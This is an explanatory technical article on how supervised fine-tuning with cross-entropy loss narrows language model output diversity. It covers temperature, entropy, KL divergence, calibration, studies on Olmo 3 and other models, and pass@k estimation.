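# Training objectives that preserve output diversity during supervised fine-tuning of language models

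## Supervised fine-tuning and what output diversity means

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the training stage in which a pretrained language model learns to reproduce example answers to prompts. It turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions, but it also tends to make the model's answers more alike. A fine-tuned model sampled twenty times on the same question often gives nearly the same answer each time, whereas the pretrained model would have given a mix of good, odd and useless answers. Researchers have proposed training objectives that aim to teach instruction following while keeping the answers varied. Some of these objectives come from image classification, and others use features specific to language models.

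### From logits to a sampled answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. From the prompt and everything written so far, the network computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A sampler draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats this until it draws a special end token. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore differ, and a single early difference can change the rest of the answer.

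The user sets $T$, the temperature. For the prompt "Name one Spanish-speaking country", the four tokens in a toy vocabulary might have logits 2, 1, 0 and −1.

| Temperature | Mexico | Spain | Peru | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.865 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 0.455 | 0.276 | 0.167 | 0.102 |

A low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

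Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, drops the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. In the example, setting $p = 0.9$ and $T = 1$ removes Chile and raises Mexico's probability from 0.64 to 0.67. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced the method as nucleus sampling. A real vocabulary has a long tail of tokens with tiny, unreliable probabilities, and a sampler that draws from all of them will eventually pick a bad one. Lecture slides from the University of Washington give a simplified illustration in which pure sampling continues "The city of Paris is" with "accordion Tuesday gravel", while top-p sampling continues it with a remark about architecture.

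If a trained model's answers are too alike, raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, whether they are good or bad, and never changes how the tokens rank by probability. At $T = 2$, a ratio of 10,000 to 1 between two tokens shrinks to 100 to 1, whether the less likely one would have begun a new approach or nonsense. If training has made a good alternative as unlikely as nonsense, no temperature setting can separate the two.

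### Training on demonstrations

Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers release checkpoints from every training stage, illustrates where SFT fits in training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes the stages for its 7-billion-parameter "Think" version. Pretraining uses about 6 trillion tokens of general text. SFT follows, on about 2.3 million worked answers generated by two other models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then uses about 200,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer. The last stage is reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts whose answers a program can check.

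Before SFT, a user has to phrase a request as text for the model to continue. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter gives the example "The capital of the United States is", which a base model continues until it happens to sample an end token. SFT data instead puts each prompt and answer in a chat template, a fixed set of markers showing whose turn it is. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the main job of SFT as putting a model's outputs into the format that later stages need. According to the paper, a base model's answers are already diverse but often badly formatted.

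The usual objective is the cross-entropy (CE) loss. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstrated answer of $L$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the answer tokens before position $t$. As Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, explain, the model reads the prompt as a fixed prefix and only the answer tokens enter the loss. If the demonstration is "Mexico", the example at $T = 1$ incurs a loss of −ln 0.644 = 0.44. If it is "Peru", the loss is 2.44. The loss falls to zero only when the demonstrated token has all the probability. Each update raises that token's logit and lowers all the others, including those of equally correct answers.

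### Entropy, KL divergence and calibration

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The four-country distribution has an entropy of 0.95 nats at temperature 1, 0.46 at temperature 0.5 and 1.25 at temperature 2. Entropy over four tokens ranges from zero, when one token has all the probability, to ln 4, or about 1.39, when all four are equally likely. Exponentiating the entropy gives an effective number of choices. At temperature 1 this is $e^{0.95}$, or about 2.6, so the distribution is about as spread out as an even choice among 2.6 countries.

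The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and the order of the two matters. With $p$ for the data and $q$ for the model, the two versions are

$$\text{forward: } D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i} \qquad \text{reverse: } D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Suppose that people asked to name a Spanish-speaking country say Mexico 49% of the time, Spain 49%, and Brazil, wrongly, 2%. A narrow model gives these answers probabilities of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, and a flat model gives each a third. Forward KL is lower for the flat model (0.32) than for the narrow one (1.24), so it favours the flat model. Reverse KL favours the narrow model, at 0.58 against 0.68 for the flat one. Forward KL grows large when a model gives very little probability to a common answer, as the narrow model does with Spain, whereas reverse KL grows large when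 a model gives too much probability to a rare answer, as the flat model does with Brazil.

Cross-entropy averaged over the data equals forward KL plus the entropy of the data. Training cannot change that entropy, so minimising either one minimises the other. Li and colleagues point out that forward KL is more practical because it can be estimated from samples of the data, whereas reverse KL requires the data's probabilities, which are unknown.

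Models narrow under cross-entropy training even though it minimises forward KL, which penalises narrowness. This is largely because of the data. An SFT set often has one demonstration per prompt, so the target distribution for that prompt puts all its probability on one answer. This is much less of a problem in pretraining, where the text is enormous and varied.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. Of all the answers to which a calibrated model gives a probability of 0.8, 80% are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gaps, as in the definition that *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses:

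$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For example, a model answers ten multiple-choice questions, each with the answer tokens A, B, C and D. On five questions, it gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.9 and gets four right. On the other five, it gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.6 and gets three right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 for the first five and 0 for the rest, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. If training then raises the probability of each of these answers to 0.99, the model still gets seven of ten right, but its ECE rises to 0.29.

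Longer answers complicate this, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings that express the same answer. To account for this, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Among three related 7-billion-parameter models, they found the base model and the SFT-only model better calibrated than the one trained with DPO after SFT. They had expected this because cross-entropy is a proper loss, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), however, reported that instruction tuning damages calibration significantly, and more so the longer it runs. The two findings may be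 compatible, because the proper-loss argument concerns new data of the kind the model trained on, and one would expect it to fail when training makes repeated passes over a small set of demonstrations.

### Four properties that come apart

Papers on this subject use "diversity" for several properties, and a model can have one while lacking another. For example, the prompt "How many divisors does 196 have?" has one correct answer, nine, but a model can reach it by listing the divisors or by factorising 196 as 2² × 7² and multiplying 3 by 3.

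Suppose one model produces sixteen samples that all use the factorisation, each in different words. Token entropy is high because many positions allow a choice of synonyms, but the method never varies. A second model begins with "List" or "Factorise" with equal probability, and each first word is followed by its own fixed text of 39 tokens. This model's entropy is 0.69 nats at the first position and zero afterwards, an average of 0.017 nats per token, yet it produces both methods.

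Calibration is also a separate property. If every sample from either model ends in "nine", the model's confidence in that answer is 100%, which is fine for 196. But if its samples also all agree on each of a hundred similar problems and it is right on only seventy, it is badly overconfident, however varied its wording and methods. Recalibrating a model also doesn't necessarily produce new answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the calibration of a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Changing the temperature does not change the ranking of the options.

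In real models, too, variety of meaning and variety of wording can move in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt from each Olmo 3 checkpoint and measured variety of meaning by the distance between sentence embeddings (numerical representations of what a text is about). On creative-writing prompts, that distance fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the final Think model, while variety of wording, measured by a length-adjusted count of distinct word sequences, rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Most of the loss in variety of meaning came during SFT, which removed 62% of the base model's variety on average across 15 tasks.

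However, fine-tuning does not always preserve variety of wording. Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, and scored them by Self-BLEU, which measures the overlap in words and phrases between answers to the same prompt. On short instruction prompts, the overlap rose in all six models. For the 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, it rose from 12.7 to 44.5 on a scale of 100. Differences in data and measures probably both contribute to the disagreement. A base model that repeats itself within an answer scores badly on a count of distinct phrases, but it can still score well on a measure that compares answers with each other, such as Self-BLEU.

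Token entropy is the easiest of these properties to compute, but the least reliable guide to the others. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) compared base models with their released instruction-tuned versions. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on coding tasks, the effective number of choices per token dropped from 4.96 to 1.27. But in a regression that controlled for answer length, the same increase in entropy was associated with a much larger increase in variety of meaning in the tuned models (a slope of 2.01) than in the base models (0.69). Much of a base model's entropy seems to come from differences that don't change the meaning. The tuned versions had been through more than SFT, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect, but it is a reason to distrust any method whose only evidence is higher entropy.

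### Where variety helps and where it does harm

Variety is most directly useful for choosing among samples. A verifier or reward model can pick the best of many answers (best-of-N), and one correct attempt in a hundred may be enough to solve a hard problem (which pass@k measures), but a hundred copies of the same answer are no better than one. Reinforcement learning also depends on variety because it can only reinforce solutions that the model sometimes produces. Developers who generate synthetic training data want many different examples, and people who ask for story ideas want more than one. When a model's samples disagree in proportion to how often it is wrong, the disagreement also indicates how reliable its answers are, and this information is lost if the model collapses to near-identical outputs.

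The base model is not necessarily the ideal. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that random tokens are maximally diverse but useless. They sampled 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended coding tasks, discarded those that failed to run, and counted two programs as the same if they gave identical outputs on the test inputs. By this measure, SFT models were clearly more diverse than their base models because many more of their programs ran.

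Some prompts should get the same answer every time. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin et al., 2025) sorts tasks into eight categories according to what would count as a meaningful difference between responses. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" allows no meaningful difference, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" allows any correct answer. A maths problem allows different strategies but only one result, and a riddle or a request for gift ideas allows far more variation. Formats should not vary either when a program expects a certain layout.

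Output diversity can be a safety risk when a model should refuse. Klypa and Cherednichenko raise the worry that a broader range of responses to a malicious prompt may include unsafe ones. Repeated sampling increases this risk. A model that refuses with probability 0.95 on each independent attempt will comply at least once in twenty attempts 64% of the time. An objective that spreads probability regardless of the prompt also does so on prompts the model should refuse.

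### Changing the loss, the data or the weights

A developer who wants to fine-tune a model without reducing its output diversity can intervene in three places. The first is the loss. Entropy terms, label smoothing and GEM (Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization, proposed by Li and colleagues) all weaken the push to put all the probability on the demonstrated token. They add little computation, but they act on token probabilities, so experiments are needed to show whether the extra entropy produces new ideas, new phrasing or errors.

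Changing the data means collecting demonstrations from more sources or mixing pretraining text back in (replay). The Olmo 3 results suggest that drawing on more sources helps preserve diversity. After SFT, variety of meaning was 38% below the base model for the "Instruct" version, whose SFT answers came from a wider mix of sources, and 62% below for Think. The comparison is confounded because Instruct's SFT started from the Think checkpoint and so recovered diversity that Think had already lost. Replay uses compute to train on text that teaches nothing new about following instructions.

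The remaining option is to leave training unchanged and average the fine-tuned parameters with the base model's. This takes almost no extra compute, but it moves the whole model back towards the base model, so it may make outputs less uniform but also weaken behaviours that SFT was meant to teach, such as formatting and refusals.

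## How cross-entropy training narrows a model's outputs

A short derivation shows how far each cross-entropy update moves each logit. Call the demonstrated token $i$. At temperature 1, the loss at its position is

$$-\log p_i = -z_i + \log \sum_k \exp(z_k)$$

Differentiating the second term with respect to a logit $z_j$ gives $\exp(z_j)/\sum_k \exp(z_k)$, which is just $p_j$. The first term contributes −1 if $j$ is the demonstrated token and nothing otherwise. Gradient descent moves each logit against its derivative, so

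$$\Delta z_j = \eta\,(y_j - p_j)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $y_j$ is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for the rest. In words, the change is the label minus the predicted probability.

Li and colleagues consider four tokens with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, where the third is the label. A step with $\eta = 1$ changes the logits by −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. Each non-label token's logit falls by that token's probability, and the label's logit rises by the sum of those decreases. Repeating the step on the same example gives the following probabilities.

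| Steps | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (label) | Token 4 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 0.261 | 0.217 | 0.434 | 0.088 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0.165 | 0.143 | 0.626 | 0.066 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.060 | 0.840 | 0.033 | 0.61 |

The first step barely changes the entropy because it mostly moves probability from the old favourite to a new one. The narrowing comes from continuing after the label has already become the most likely token. (The table lets the logits move freely. In a real network the update changes weights that many contexts share, so the numbers would differ.)

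### Two complaints about the loss

Li and colleagues' first objection is that the update lowers every alternative, however sensible. If the demonstration reads "I like coffee", training lowers "tea" more than it lowers nonsense, because each alternative's logit falls in proportion to its probability. In the table, token 1 starts out four times as likely as token 4, but after five steps it is only twice as likely. If token 1 were "tea" and token 4 a poor continuation, training would have erased part of the distinction the model had learned between them.

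They also object that nothing stops the process. Each step raises the label's logit by $1 - p_i$, an amount that shrinks during training but reaches zero only when the label has all the probability.

A real model never gets that far, but there is reason to expect it to move in that direction. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) point to a known result about linear classifiers. If some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, doubling all the weights makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss. No finite setting is best, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights and the probabilities approach 0 or 1. Dang and colleagues think something similar probably happens when large reasoning models overfit, though they prove it only for the linear case.

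### The reply: more answers, not a new loss

Both complaints depend on each context having a single label. Suppose 60% of demonstrations continue "I like" with "coffee" and 40% with "tea". The average change to the logit for "tea" is then $\eta\,(0.4 - p_{\text{tea}})$. This is positive when the model gives "tea" a probability below 0.4 and zero when the two match, so the model keeps both answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that minimizing cross-entropy over the whole population of answers amounts to matching the true distribution, but they argue that SFT data are too limited for this to apply.

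Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, turn the reply into a theorem. They measure diversity by the collision probability, the chance that two independent samples for the same prompt coincide:

$$C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2$$

In the four-token example it is 0.30 at the start and 0.71 after five steps. If $p$ is the distribution of answers in the target population and $q$ is the model's, then

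$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The right-hand side is the square root of the forward KL divergence, which cross-entropy training reduces. A model whose population loss is close enough to the optimum therefore cannot have collapsed.

For long answers, however, being "close enough" requires a very small divergence at each token, because the divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at its tokens. A model that is off by only 0.01 nats per token has a total divergence of 2 nats over 200 tokens. The bound then allows a gap of 1.4, which is no restriction because the gap can't exceed 1.

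The experiments are more persuasive than the bound. Skobelev and colleagues used plain cross-entropy to fine-tune four small instruction-tuned models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt gave a demographic group, a question and its options. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times those of the human respondents. Beyond about 3,000 training examples, all twelve combinations of model and survey had a median collision probability within 10% of the human level.

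Smaller datasets could reduce diversity further. The model closest to human diversity at the start, Qwen3.5-2B, rose to 2.22 times the human collision probability on one survey before recovering. Part of the reason is sampling error. Suppose the true split between two answers is even, and models trained on different small samples learn either 70/30 or 30/70. They are right on average, but each has a collision probability of 0.58 instead of 0.5. Skobelev and colleagues show that this scatter always pushes towards collapse, as does the square of any systematic error. A third term, which depends on how the systematic error lines up with the target, can push either way. The algebra supports their conclusion that SFT has no built-in tendency towards either collapse or excess diversity. But when they trained 10,000 small transformers from random initialisation on a synthetic language, collapse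 was more common, and excess diversity appeared only with the least data.

Surveys are also an easy case, since each answer is one option from a short list and many people have answered the same question. The same team ran a test closer to ordinary SFT, in which they trained four models on accepted human solutions to coding problems and compared how much the programs varied in structure. Before training, two models wrote more varied programs than the human programmers and two wrote less varied ones. All four moved towards the human level.

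### Varying the number of answers

Most SFT datasets have one answer per prompt. In *Reasoning Path Divergence*, Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of including more. They fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 300 worked maths solutions, using either one solution for each of 300 problems or three solutions for each of 100 problems. The two resulting models did about equally well on a single attempt. With 16 attempts, the model trained on three solutions per problem scored 2.8 points higher on average across three benchmarks, and 5.0 points higher on problems from the 2024 AIME, a competition for American school students.

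Ju and colleagues chose the three solutions to be as different as possible, so this comparison can't separate the effect of more answers from the effect of more varied ones. Varied solutions are also hard to find. They used a language model to examine 1,600 problems, each with at least ten usable solutions, and it classified 58% of the problems as having solutions that all followed essentially the same strategy.

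*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) separates the effect of varied training solutions from the effect of having more of them. Its method has a model write several solutions to each coding problem, each time showing it the earlier ones and asking for a different one. The model then trains on all of them as ordinary demonstrations, with no check on whether they are correct. On three benchmarks, this raised the chance of at least one success in 100 or more attempts by 10.8, 12.5 and 12.4 points. When the model wrote the same number of solutions independently, the changes were 0.7, 1.8 and −3.4 points, because training on them mostly reinforced the model's existing tendencies.

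Using several teachers can also make the training data more varied. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compared twelve solutions per prompt from twelve models with twelve from a single model. A 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on the twelve-teacher data performed better after subsequent reinforcement learning. Choosing solutions that used different approaches also helped when they all came from one teacher.

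Training on more reference answers does not guarantee better accuracy. *ProFit* (2026) reports that moving from one reference answer to three brought marginal gains on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, and a slight drop, from 34.1% to 33.5%, on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond. It attributes these results to multiple references pulling the model in conflicting directions. The GPQA-Diamond drop is small enough to be noise, but it is no evidence that extra references help on that benchmark.

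### Repeated passes over the data

To measure the effect of repetition, Dang and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 30,000 rephrased maths problems for ten epochs (complete passes over the data) and drew 100 solutions per test question from successive checkpoints. As training went on, the shares of distinct final answers and distinct sequences of arithmetic operations fell, and the solutions became closer in meaning. By the end, the model put most of its probability on a single line of reasoning for each question. Accuracy on one attempt improved throughout, but the chance of at least one success in many attempts peaked early and then fell.

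The effect was milder in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for five epochs on OpenThoughts, a broader set of 114,000 maths, science and coding questions. Model size, data and number of epochs all changed at once, so this run can't show which mattered.

Narrowing can also happen without repetition. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned three models on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, in which one option expressed, say, an individualist value and the other a collectivist one. The labels always took the same side. Within a small fraction of the first epoch, the models chose that side on nearly all held-out questions, including those about work and family, two topics left out of training. The models had learned a general preference from the one-sided labels, and a larger set of prompts with equally one-sided answers would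 presumably teach it just as well.

With further training, the models also became worse at taking the other side when prompted to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which option expressed it. Fine-tuning on recognition questions alone restored much of this ability and left the default preference largely in place, so at least some of what SFT suppresses can be recovered.

### How large the narrowing is

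The same base model can appear to lose almost no output diversity or a great deal. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with cross-entropy and scored the answers by Self-BLEU, as did Klypa and Cherednichenko. The table gives 100 minus the Self-BLEU score, so higher numbers mean more varied wording.

| Study | Test prompts | Base model | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 100 general questions | 73.6 | 71.1 |
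| Klypa and Cherednichenko | Short stories | 88.5 | 77.4 |
| Klypa and Cherednichenko | Short instructions | 87.8 | 55.5 |

The other two measures in Li and colleagues' paper, which aims to fix this narrowing, also changed little. With 32 answers per question, the share of distinct word sequences within an answer fell from 23.3% to 22.5%, and the distance between sentence embeddings fell from 14.2 to 13.9 on a scale of 100.

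Prompting probably explains some of the gap between the studies. Li and colleagues put five worked examples in the base model's prompt to get usable answers, and they suggest that this slightly restricted its outputs. A restricted baseline makes the loss of diversity look smaller. *The Price of Format* (2025) found that the same instruction-tuned model generally gave more varied answers without the chat template, so some of the apparent change in the model may be a response to the template. The training data also differed. Li and colleagues used UltraFeedback, which collects answers from several models, while Klypa and Cherednichenko used Alpaca.

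Klypa and Cherednichenko's results are the more convincing evidence that the loss of diversity can be large, because wording became less varied in eleven of their twelve comparisons. The exception was Qwen3-8B on short stories, where Self-BLEU overlap fell slightly from 24.9 to 22.3. That model was a poor stand-in for a base model because it had already been through post-training and tended to reason step by step before SFT. Quality rose as variety fell, with a language model grading the Llama stories 3.5 out of 5 before SFT and 4.7 after.

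Some of the variety a model loses consists of wrong answers, which are not worth preserving. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much by comparing the loss of variety in meaning across all answers with the loss among correct answers only. On tasks with checkable formatting instructions, 83% of the drop remained among correct answers. The figure was 57–64% for maths, 38% for one set of coding problems and under 10% for another. These results cover all of post-training, not just supervised fine-tuning, but they show how much a raw diversity score can mislead on code.

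### When entropy goes up instead

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B for three epochs on 46,000 maths problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Their paper, *Learning While Staying Curious*, reports seemingly contradictory effects on entropy. The training chart shows entropy collapsing during SFT, but the results table gives an average token entropy of 0.15 nats for the original model and 0.31 after ordinary SFT.

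Both can be true if entropy rises early in training and then falls without returning to its starting point. The original model's entropy was already low, at 0.15 nats, or about 1.16 effective choices per token. The demonstrations were less predictable to the model than its own samples, with an average token probability of 71% against 76%. Long solutions by a reasoning model also contain words such as "wait" and "alternatively", after which the text can continue in several ways. Training on such solutions should raise entropy at first, and repeated passes over the same 46,000 solutions should then lower it. This is an inference from the reported figures, but it matches the gradient's expected effect on a confident model trained on less predictable text.

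Higher token entropy doesn't mean more varied final answers. On the MATH benchmark, *TMS* (2026) found that SFT with one reference solution per problem improved accuracy but sharply reduced the entropy of the final answers. This entropy falls when more samples give the same answer, even if they reach it in different ways.

In one case, SFT increased the variety of the decisions themselves. *Learning How to Cube* (2026) trained a small model to choose how to split hard logic problems into easier ones. SFT made the model's first choices more varied from run to run, whereas DPO did not. The paper's explanation is that the teacher's decisions within one run depend on one another, but the student learns the overall distribution across many runs, which is flatter. Cross-entropy training behaved as the population argument predicts here because the demonstrations differed from one another.

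### SFT or the stages after it

Early work often blamed preference training for the loss of diversity. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made summaries less varied, both for a single input and across inputs. As Skobelev and colleagues note, it found no meaningful differences in diversity for instruction following. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn et al., 2024) then measured each step of a controlled pipeline and found that SFT and reward-based training had different effects on the spread of next-token predictions and on the variety of finished outputs. Which stage appears responsible therefore depends partly on which of these a study measures.

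Karouzos and colleagues give the most detailed recent breakdown, using the Olmo 3 checkpoints. The table shows how much the variety of meaning changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

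SFT caused the largest share of the lost variety in Think and Instruct, the two versions that used it. DPO removed little from Think, which had little variety left, but much more from Instruct. RL-Zero, which applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, kept nearly all of the variety, but its variants solved only 50–61% of grade-school maths problems on one attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

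Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think's answers lack variety because the model reasons before it answers. Suppressing the reasoning lowered accuracy on hard tasks and restored almost no variety, so the narrowing is in the weights.

The training stages are not independent. After SFT, the Instruct model's outputs were far more varied than the Think model's, but by the end of training they were slightly less varied. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the mix of training data affects when and how abruptly a model loses diversity, but perhaps not how much remains at the end. Even if a loss function preserves diversity during SFT, the model could still lose it during DPO.

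## Measuring lost diversity with repeated sampling

When a program can check the answers, narrowing can be tested by sampling the model many times on each problem and measuring how much the extra attempts help. If they hardly help, the model is probably repeating itself. The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. Its benchmark score is the average pass@k over all the problems.

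### Estimating pass@k

Researchers have to estimate $p$ from a limited number of samples. Suppose a model gets 2 of 10 samples right and the goal is to estimate its pass@5. Plugging 0.2 into the formula gives $1 - 0.8^5 = 0.672$. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this plug-in estimate is too low on average. To evaluate Codex, an early code-writing model, they drew $n$ samples per problem, counted the $c$ correct ones and used

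$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ samples that contain no correct answer. In the example, 56 of the 252 groups of five contain none, so the estimate is $1 - 56/252 \approx 0.778$.

The higher figure comes from the formula that is correct on average. A model that solves the problem 20% of the time has a pass@5 of 0.672. The plug-in formula gives that value when exactly 2 of 10 answers are correct, but the number correct varies from one set of 10 to the next. Over all the counts the model could produce, the estimates from the second formula average exactly 0.672, while the plug-in estimates average only 0.594. The plug-in average is too low because the estimate falls more when a sample has too few correct answers than it rises when a sample has too many.

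This bias vanishes when a model is always right or always wrong, so the plug-in formula tends to penalise a varied model more than a collapsed one. Dang and colleagues used this formula, with 100 samples per problem, to track pass@k during SFT, so their figures probably understate the loss of diversity.

The number of samples also matters. *N-GRPO* (2026) points out that when $n = k$, the unbiased formula only checks whether any sample was correct. This gives a yes or no for each problem, which is a noisy estimate of a probability. According to *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024), researchers usually set $n$ equal to $k$ anyway to save compute. Chen, Tworek and colleagues drew 200 samples for values of $k$ up to 100.

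### Why pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

On a single problem, anything that raises pass@1 also raises pass@k. One can rise while the other falls only when a benchmark averages over several problems. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós et al., 2025) gives an example with two problems. Model A gives the same answer every time it attempts a problem, and that answer is right for one problem and wrong for the other. Model B answers each problem correctly 10% of the time.

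| Attempts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 6 | 50% | 47% |
| 7 | 50% | 52% |
| 16 | 50% | 81% |
| 64 | 50% | 99.9% |

Model A is five times as accurate on one attempt, but Model B overtakes it at seven.

Chen, Raventós and colleagues found that cross-entropy training makes a real model more like Model A. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model to give only the final answers to 12,000 problems from MATH, then tested it on 500 others.

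| Epoch | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

The smaller model's accuracy on one attempt rose with every epoch, while its accuracy on about 4,000 attempts fell by 19.5 points. A 70-billion-parameter model lost 18.3 points in the same test. The team traced the fall to overconfidence. During training, the smaller model assigned increasing probability to its greedy answer, and by the end few of its highly confident answers were correct.

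The effect was milder when the training data included worked solutions. Pass@1 rose from 4.3% after one epoch to 9.9% after five, and pass@16 rose from 30.2% to 40.9%. Pass@16 was slightly higher after three epochs, at 41.6%, but the difference is small enough to be noise. This result is more relevant in practice because models that solve hard maths problems normally write out their working.

### A bound based on the spread of errors

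Dang and colleagues express the same trade-off as a bound. Let $\rho_x$ be the probability that the model solves problem $x$ on one attempt, so that $1-\rho_x$ is its error rate on that problem. For $k \ge 2$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{pass@}k] \le 1 - \Big(\big(\mathbb{E}[1-\rho_x]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(\rho_x)\Big)^{k/2}$$

The averages and the variance are taken across the test problems. A higher average error rate or a larger spread of error rates between problems lowers the ceiling. SFT can reduce the average while increasing the spread, by making the model always or never solve problems that it used to solve sometimes. Dang and colleagues observed this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where the error rates clustered near 0 and 1 with longer training.

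The histograms are better evidence than the bound, which is exact at $k=2$ but can become very loose as $k$ grows. With ten attempts, the bound for Model A is 97%, but its true score is 50%. For Model B, both are 65%. Comparing only the bounds would therefore favor Model A, even though Model B scores higher. The variance also depends on the benchmark, since a mixture of trivial and impossible problems gives any model a wide spread of error rates.

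### Choosing one answer from many

Pass@k assumes that a correct answer can be recognised among the samples. Unit tests can do this for code, and proof checkers for formal proofs. A user who asks an ordinary question has no such tool, so they need another way to choose an answer.

In best-of-N sampling, a reward model scores $N$ answers and the user sees the highest-scoring one. If a perfect verifier replaces the reward model, best-of-N accuracy equals pass@N. With an imperfect scorer, accuracy can be much lower. A version of Codex further trained on correct standalone functions solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, choosing one that passed the unit tests raised this to 77.5%, but choosing the one to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token raised it only to 44.5%.

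A flawed reward model can also make extra variety harmful. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are wrong but have a feature that makes the reward model score them above all others. There is a 63% chance that at least one appears among 100 samples, and best-of-N will then choose it. A model that never produces such answers avoids this problem, even if its answers are otherwise less varied.

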